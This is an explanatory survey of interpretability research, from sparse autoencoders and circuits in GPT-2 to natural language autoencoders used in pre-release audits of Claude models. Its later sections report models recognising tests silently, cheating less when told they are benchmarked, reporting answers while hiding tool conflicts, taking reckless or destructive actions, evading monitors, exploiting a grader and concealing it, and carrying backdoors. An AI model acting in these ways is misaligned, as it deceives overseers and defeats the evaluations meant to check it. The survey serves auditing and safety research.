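Gao and colleagues found that their formula for an autoencoder's error fitted much better with a constant term for error that extra features don't remove. For GPT-4, with 32 features active at a time, the fitted term is about 20% of the variance. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise that an autoencoder can hardly capture. The formula can't hold for unlimited sizes, since an autoencoder with a separate feature for every possible activation would have no error. Such an autoencoder would also explain nothing, so low error alone doesn't show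 that the features are good.

The rise in loss is easier to interpret than a percentage of loss recovered. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports a rise of 0.142 for a public autoencoder on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, which corresponds to 98.6% recovered. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rise of 0.081, from a loss of 3.958, with a different autoencoder. Keeping the direction with the most variation out of the autoencoder and restoring it afterwards reduced the rise to 0.074. This removed only 8% of the rise in GPT-2, compared with 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so most of GPT-2's error has some other source.

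Neuronpedia lists six collections of GPT-2 small features that OpenAI and others published between December 2023 and July 2024. Anyone can look up what activates a feature in any layer of the residual stream. An explanation of the model would also have to show how the features in one layer produce those in the next. Small errors in each layer can also build up when researchers replace every layer at once.

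### How many prompts can anyone explain?

Attribution graphs link features in different layers, one prompt at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimated that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

This doesn't mean the researchers can explain a quarter of Haiku's behaviour, because they picked the prompts and judged for themselves which graphs were satisfying. They also describe their published examples as a biased sample and write that even these successes capture only "a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model". For example, they found features for a planned rhyme in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned the rhyme, or their substitute network may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

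Researchers can't calculate what percentage of all behaviour the known mechanisms explain, because nobody has a complete list of behaviours to divide by. For GPT-2 small, they can measure how much of one component's effect an account explains on ordinary text, rather than on a chosen task. For example, copy suppression explains 76.9% of the direct effect of head 10.7, which is one of 144 attention heads in a model that also has 36,864 MLP neurons.

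### An attempt to take apart a whole model

Bushnaq and colleagues tried to decompose the weights, rather than the activations, of a whole small model. They trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights and applied their method to everything except the embedding and unembedding matrices. That left about 28 million weights, a third of what GPT-2 small has outside its own embedding matrices. Related work had been much narrower. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended an earlier version of the method to small transformers, and Bushnaq and colleagues report that this earlier version had covered only a single layer of GPT-2 small.

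Their method writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ꜀ u꜀v꜀ᵀ

Given an input x, piece c adds u꜀ to the output, scaled by how far x points along v꜀. Another network estimates which pieces matter at each token. In training, the model's output has to stay roughly the same when the method fully or partly removes any combination of the pieces estimated not to matter. The method searches for the combinations that change the output most.

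The finished decomposition used 9,972 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the loss with different pieces in place:

| Pieces kept | Loss | Share of training at which the original model had this loss |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| those that matter, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
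| only those that matter | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

By this measure, decomposing every layer of the small model degraded performance about as much as replacing one layer of GPT-4 with Gao and colleagues' autoencoder. The comparison is rough because the models differ so much in size and training.

The decomposition also fails under a search for harmful combinations of changes to the pieces that supposedly don't matter. After 20 steps of the search, the model's predicted probabilities had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original ones, where 0 means no change. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this failure, but they don't think a decomposition should necessarily withstand every such search.

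A transcoder with more features tends to split a broad feature into narrower ones, so the number of features depends partly on the transcoder. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with the maximum number of pieces set at between half and four times the original. By a stricter count, it used 6,500 to 7,000 pieces each time, which is good evidence that the number reflects something about the model.

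In the attention layer the researchers studied most closely, the pieces had recognisable roles. One responded to the word "it", and another to line breaks and the ends of texts. Most pieces spanned several heads. If the same is true of GPT-2 small, a circuit made of whole heads may not match the units the model actually uses.

Dividing a model into pieces does not by itself explain its behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues divided a model into nearly 10,000 pieces, but traced how they work together for only a few behaviours, such as choosing between "his" and "her" and closing brackets. The pieces form about 50 million pairs, and the researchers have not described most of those interactions.

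### Complete explanation or useful partial accounts?

Bushnaq and colleagues think a complete explanation is a realistic aim. In their post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they describe the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". Goodfire, where several of them work, presents it as a step towards explaining a model without imposing researchers' abstractions on it.

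Researchers who break a model's weights into parts argue that a collection of attribution graphs doesn't add up to a description of the model, because each graph describes a substitute network on one prompt. Their parts come from the model's actual weights and are the same for every prompt, so findings about different prompts should combine into one account. That account could predict how the model will behave on unfamiliar text and how editing its weights will change that behaviour. As a first test, they edited a small model's weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions.

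The argument assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that without this, a network would have no separable parts to find. The model needs only a small number of pieces at each token, which supports the assumption. But with only those pieces in place, it predicts text no better than it did after about 12% of its training. Either the method has missed parts that matter, which a better method could find, or some of the model's ability is spread across too many parts for a short list to capture, however good the method.

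Lindsey and colleagues defend partial explanations by comparing their tools to a microscope, which people value for the discoveries it makes possible. They treat each case study as proof that a mechanism exists in a particular context, and that proof holds even if most of the model remains unexplained. For example, their experiments on Haiku's rhymes are evidence that it can plan a line's ending in advance, whatever share of its poems they can explain.

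*The price of knowing how a network computes* argues that anyone with a specific question should test it directly, because measuring the whole mechanism takes much more evidence. Testing the three-head claim about GPT-2 small took 73 times as many swaps when the test also gathered evidence about every other candidate set. Direct testing also works for questions about safety. In five models trained to follow instructions, 120 to 200 trials were enough to show that removing one direction from the residual stream stops refusals of more than 90% of harmful requests. Finding the direction had taken several thousand trials, but the researchers didn't need to know how the rest of the model worked.

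Partial accounts are much less useful for showing that a model has no other mechanism of a given kind. Finding one set of three heads that works proves that three are enough, but to prove that two are not, researchers have to rule out every pair. In the larger models that He and colleagues tested, this took between 110,000 and 330,000 swaps, and the number of possible sets grows rapidly with the number of heads in each. Determining whether anything in a model could produce a harmful behaviour is the same kind of problem. A reliable decomposition of the whole model would help most here, because it would give researchers a finite list of parts to check.

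## Do the findings carry over to newer models, and are those examined before release?

Some mechanisms, such as induction heads, recur across many language models. However, the neurons and heads researchers map in one model often have no exact match in another, so findings about GPT-2 small suggest what to look for in a new model, but researchers still have to study that model directly. In 2026, Anthropic inspected the activations of several new models before releasing them. It looked mainly for states that matter to safety, such as signs that a model recognises that it is being tested, and much less for the step-by-step mechanisms researchers have described in older models.

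### Neurons shared across training runs

Training starts from random weights, so two models with the same design and training text can end up with different neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured these differences in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, using copies of GPT-2 small and medium that Stanford researchers had trained from five random seeds.

They ran the models on 100 million tokens and calculated how closely each neuron's activations in one model tracked those of every neuron in the other four. Among thousands of candidates, some will match fairly well by chance. The researchers therefore also multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which mixes the neurons together, and looked for the best match among the mixtures:

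excess correlation = average over the other four models of (best match with a neuron − best match with a mixture)

A neuron counted as universal if its best matches with other neurons averaged over 0.5 higher than its best matches with mixtures of neurons. For example, a neuron that averaged 0.8 with other neurons and 0.2 with mixtures would qualify, with a difference of 0.6. In GPT-2 small, 4.16% of the neurons were universal, compared with about 1.3% in GPT-2 medium and in Pythia-160m. These figures are low for models that share a design and training text, which should make matches easier to find.

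The share of neurons that count as universal depends heavily on the cutoff. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the small models, found that three quarters of the way through training, 11.33% of neurons were universal at a cutoff of 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one point in training were still universal at the next.

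The neurons that recur across training runs are usually easy to describe. Some respond to one letter of the alphabet, a comma just before the current token, or medical text. One lowers the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, most of which would be years. Besides the confidence neurons, Gurnee and colleagues found recurring neurons that control how much an attention head attends to the first token, which in effect switches the head on or off.

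A neuron without a match may still do something that the other models do with a group of neurons. Nandan and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoder features align across models better than single neurons do. All the retrained models also handle the name task, although it takes fewer heads to change their answer than in OpenAI's original.

Nandan and colleagues report that zeroing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions far more than zeroing all the others, which had little effect. Taken literally, this means GPT-2 small could lose about 94% of its neurons with little change in its predictions. That is surprising, because a small Gemma 3 model needs many of its neurons at each token. Much of the damage from zeroing the universal neurons also came from the first layer, and GPT-2 small depends heavily on that layer's feed-forward block.

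### What survives distillation

Distillation trains a smaller model to reproduce a larger model's predicted probabilities. DistilGPT-2 is a six-layer model made from GPT-2 small in this way. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, checked whether it still has the circuits for choosing names and comparing years:

| Measure | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 124 million | 82 million |
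| Perplexity on short stories (lower is better) | 11.54 | 17.55 |
| Prefers the right name | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Average lead of the right name, in logits | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Accuracy on comparing years | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Total probability of later years | 0.855 | 0.750 |

DistilGPT-2 does worse than guessing at picking the right name, because it tends to favour the name that appears twice. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that it may favour names it has seen more often, but they did not test this. No attention head had replaced the name movers. A few had similar attention patterns, but none favoured the right name.

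Faumi and Sumanathilaka list 26 heads for the name circuit, a slightly different selection from Wang and colleagues'. They treat the seven in layers 0 to 5 (three previous-token heads, two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads) as available in DistilGPT-2, and the other 19 as absent. When they restored the seven heads' activations one at a time, the answer hardly improved, though the induction heads had a small effect.

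Distillation preserved year comparison much better. Head 9.1 in GPT-2 and head 4.1 in DistilGPT-2 both attend to the start year, and their attention patterns had an average correlation of 0.945. The layers that contributed most to the answer were 9 and 10 in GPT-2 and 4 and 5 in DistilGPT-2. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that distillation moved the comparison to an earlier layer. However, they did not test head 4.1 causally by patching it, so the evidence that it does the same job as head 9.1 is the similarity of the two heads' attention patterns. Moreover, Hanna and colleagues attribute the comparison to the feed-forward blocks, not the attention heads.

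The two heads may match for a simpler reason. DistilGPT-2 began as a copy of every other layer of GPT-2, so its layer 4 did not come from GPT-2's layer 4. Both heads are number 1 in their layer, which suggests that head 4.1 started as a copy of 9.1 and kept its function. If the copying included layer 9, it skipped layers 8 and 10, which contain two of the four S-inhibition heads and one of the three main name movers. The loss of those layers could explain why the name circuit failed. The count of 19 missing heads would also be wrong, because it relies on layer number.

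### Circuits in larger models

Some abilities, such as answering multiple-choice questions, appear only in larger models, so researchers cannot study them in GPT-2. In Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, the model with 7 billion weights picked the right letter 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the model with 70 billion picked it 68% of the time. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how the larger model, once it has identified the right answer, outputs the matching letter.

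Chinchilla 70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 heads in all. Lieberum and colleagues found that 32 heads and 13 feed-forward blocks accounted for 80% of the direct push towards the right letter. When they patched all 45 from a question with a different answer, the model mostly switched to that answer's letter. They propose these steps:

1. Feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers add information about each label at the positions of A, B, C and D.
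2. "Content gatherer" heads at the final token attend to the text of the right answer and carry information about it to the end.
3. "Correct letter" heads use that information to attend to the matching label, and raise its logit.

The researchers did not test every connection. They also left out how Chinchilla knows which answer is right.

To find out what information the correct letter heads use, the researchers reduced the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions, which did not reduce performance on ordinary questions. They suspected that these dimensions encode something like "second item in the list". If so, the heads should work just as well with other labels. With random letters such as O, E, B and P, patching the reduced signal recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With numbers as labels, the heads contributed almost nothing, and Chinchilla itself did badly.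 The methods developed on GPT-2 worked on a model more than 500 times its size, but the explanation covers only part of what the heads do.

Later work has found related heads in other models. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), which covers four model families, describes "decision heads" that attend mainly to the text of the options, as Chinchilla's content gatherers do. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) also treats choosing an answer and linking it to a symbol as two stages.

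The name task gives a more direct comparison between old and new models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* examined three sizes of GPT-2 along with Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. In all six, the researchers could reverse the answer by intervening on a small set of directions at the final token. The models still differ in detail. Removing directions at the repeated name was enough to bring GPT-2 small's choice close to chance, but the other five models also required removing directions at the final token.

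Whether findings carry over may depend less on a model's size than on its design. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, in which groups of attention heads share keys and values. Circuits for names, repeated text and facts were concentrated in fewer components in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia models of comparable size. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found different circuits in three models with about a billion weights each, and warns that a circuit mapped in Llama 3 70B might not exist in Claude or GPT-4. That warning is an extrapolation, since the study did not test models that large.

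### Natural language autoencoders

If each new model needs its own investigation, developers need methods that are quick enough to use before release. In May 2026, Anthropic published one that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the model under study:

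1. The verbaliser receives a single activation in place of a token's input vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation.

Training rewards both copies for a small difference between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ. The usual score is the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − average activation|²)

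Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The researchers first trained the copies on summaries of text written by another Claude model, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two copies could develop a private code and still score well, so a high score doesn't show that the paragraphs mean what they appear to mean. To check for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the paragraphs, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning.

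The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to rhyme with "grab it", the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

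### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while deciding whether to release Opus 4.6. Early versions had sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. In one case, the descriptions referred to a Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question was in English but the answer was still in another language.

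In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculation whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

The audit also found signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail the engineer. Opus 4.6 did not do so, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but the description of one activation included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

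No one can directly observe whether a model interprets a situation as a test, so the researchers checked whether the signs became more or less common when expected. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare tests with ordinary use | signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and in 4% of ordinary coding sessions |
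| Push activations towards or away from "being tested" | signs rose or fell as expected on all six tests |
| Rewrite the tests to look more realistic | signs fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests, though some differences were within the noise |

On seven of the ten tests in the first row, the model's written output never mentioned that it was being tested. The second check provides limited evidence because the researchers derived the push from prompts stating that the model was being tested. It shows that the verbaliser can detect such a signal, but not that the signal arises in the same form on its own.

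Some of the descriptions that counted as awareness mention only a benchmark's format, such as "a complex GPQA-style question". A model could recognise the format without changing its answer. The researchers accept that their figures can be used to compare tests but don't measure how strongly the model suspects it is being tested.

### Internal inspection in the system cards of 2026

Developers publish their safety tests in system cards, which are much longer than the release documents of GPT-2 or GPT-J. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic says the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. Anthropic also reports that the model sometimes recognized tests or reasoned about grades without showing this in its writing.

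By November, Anthropic was measuring whether a model's awareness of being tested affected what it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a particular choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

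cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of how the model would have behaved otherwise. If awareness makes a model more careful, tests will make it look safer than it is. An outside experiment suggests that this can happen. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task.

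OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a related measure, "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. This leaves out anything the model doesn't write down. OpenAI also monitors Astra's actions and written reasoning, and it requires the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than earlier models and can sometimes evade monitors. Inspecting activations is therefore more useful as a separate source of evidence.

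### What these audits can miss

Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder doesn't show how the model computed an activation or which components will use it. An audit using one could therefore detect that a model represents a test without finding the attention heads that carry this information, and it would not map a circuit like GPT-2 small's name circuit.

The descriptions also contain false details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims recurring at several tokens were also more reliable. They could establish this only for claims about the text, because claims about the model's own state can't be checked against the text.

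The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Describing only a sample can miss even what the model states openly. In the blackmail test, descriptions of 50 sampled tokens showed awareness less often than the model's own writing did.

A natural language autoencoder can miss a model's motive, depending on which layer it reads. Anthropic researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. AI agents using an autoencoder that read a layer just before the middle of the model could identify the motive without seeing the training data. Autoencoders that read a layer two-thirds of the way through, the depth used for Opus 4.6, revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind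 them.

A model may also be unable to describe some of its activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Other interpretability methods can sometimes detect the trigger when the model cannot describe it, so an audit that relied only on verbal descriptions could miss it.
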